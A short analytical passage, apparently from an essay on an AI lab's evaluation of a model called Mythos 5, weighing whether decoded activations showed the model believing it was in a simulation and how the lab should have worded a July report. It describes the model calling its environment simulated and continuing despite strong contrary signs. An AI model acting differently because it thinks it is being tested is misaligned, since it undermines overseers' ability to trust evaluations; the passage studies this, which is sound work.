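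Storing activations during the runs would have removed the doubt about whether the decoded states were the original ones, but it wouldn't have made the decoders more accurate or settled what counts as believing that one is in a simulation. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning. For Mythos 5, "no agreed standard" is therefore at least as important a reason for the open entries as missing evidence.

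Anthropic could have avoided the July mistake without an agreed theory of belief. It could have written that Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, that the model continued after meeting strong signs that it wasn't, and that nobody had yet tested whether the description affected the model's actions.
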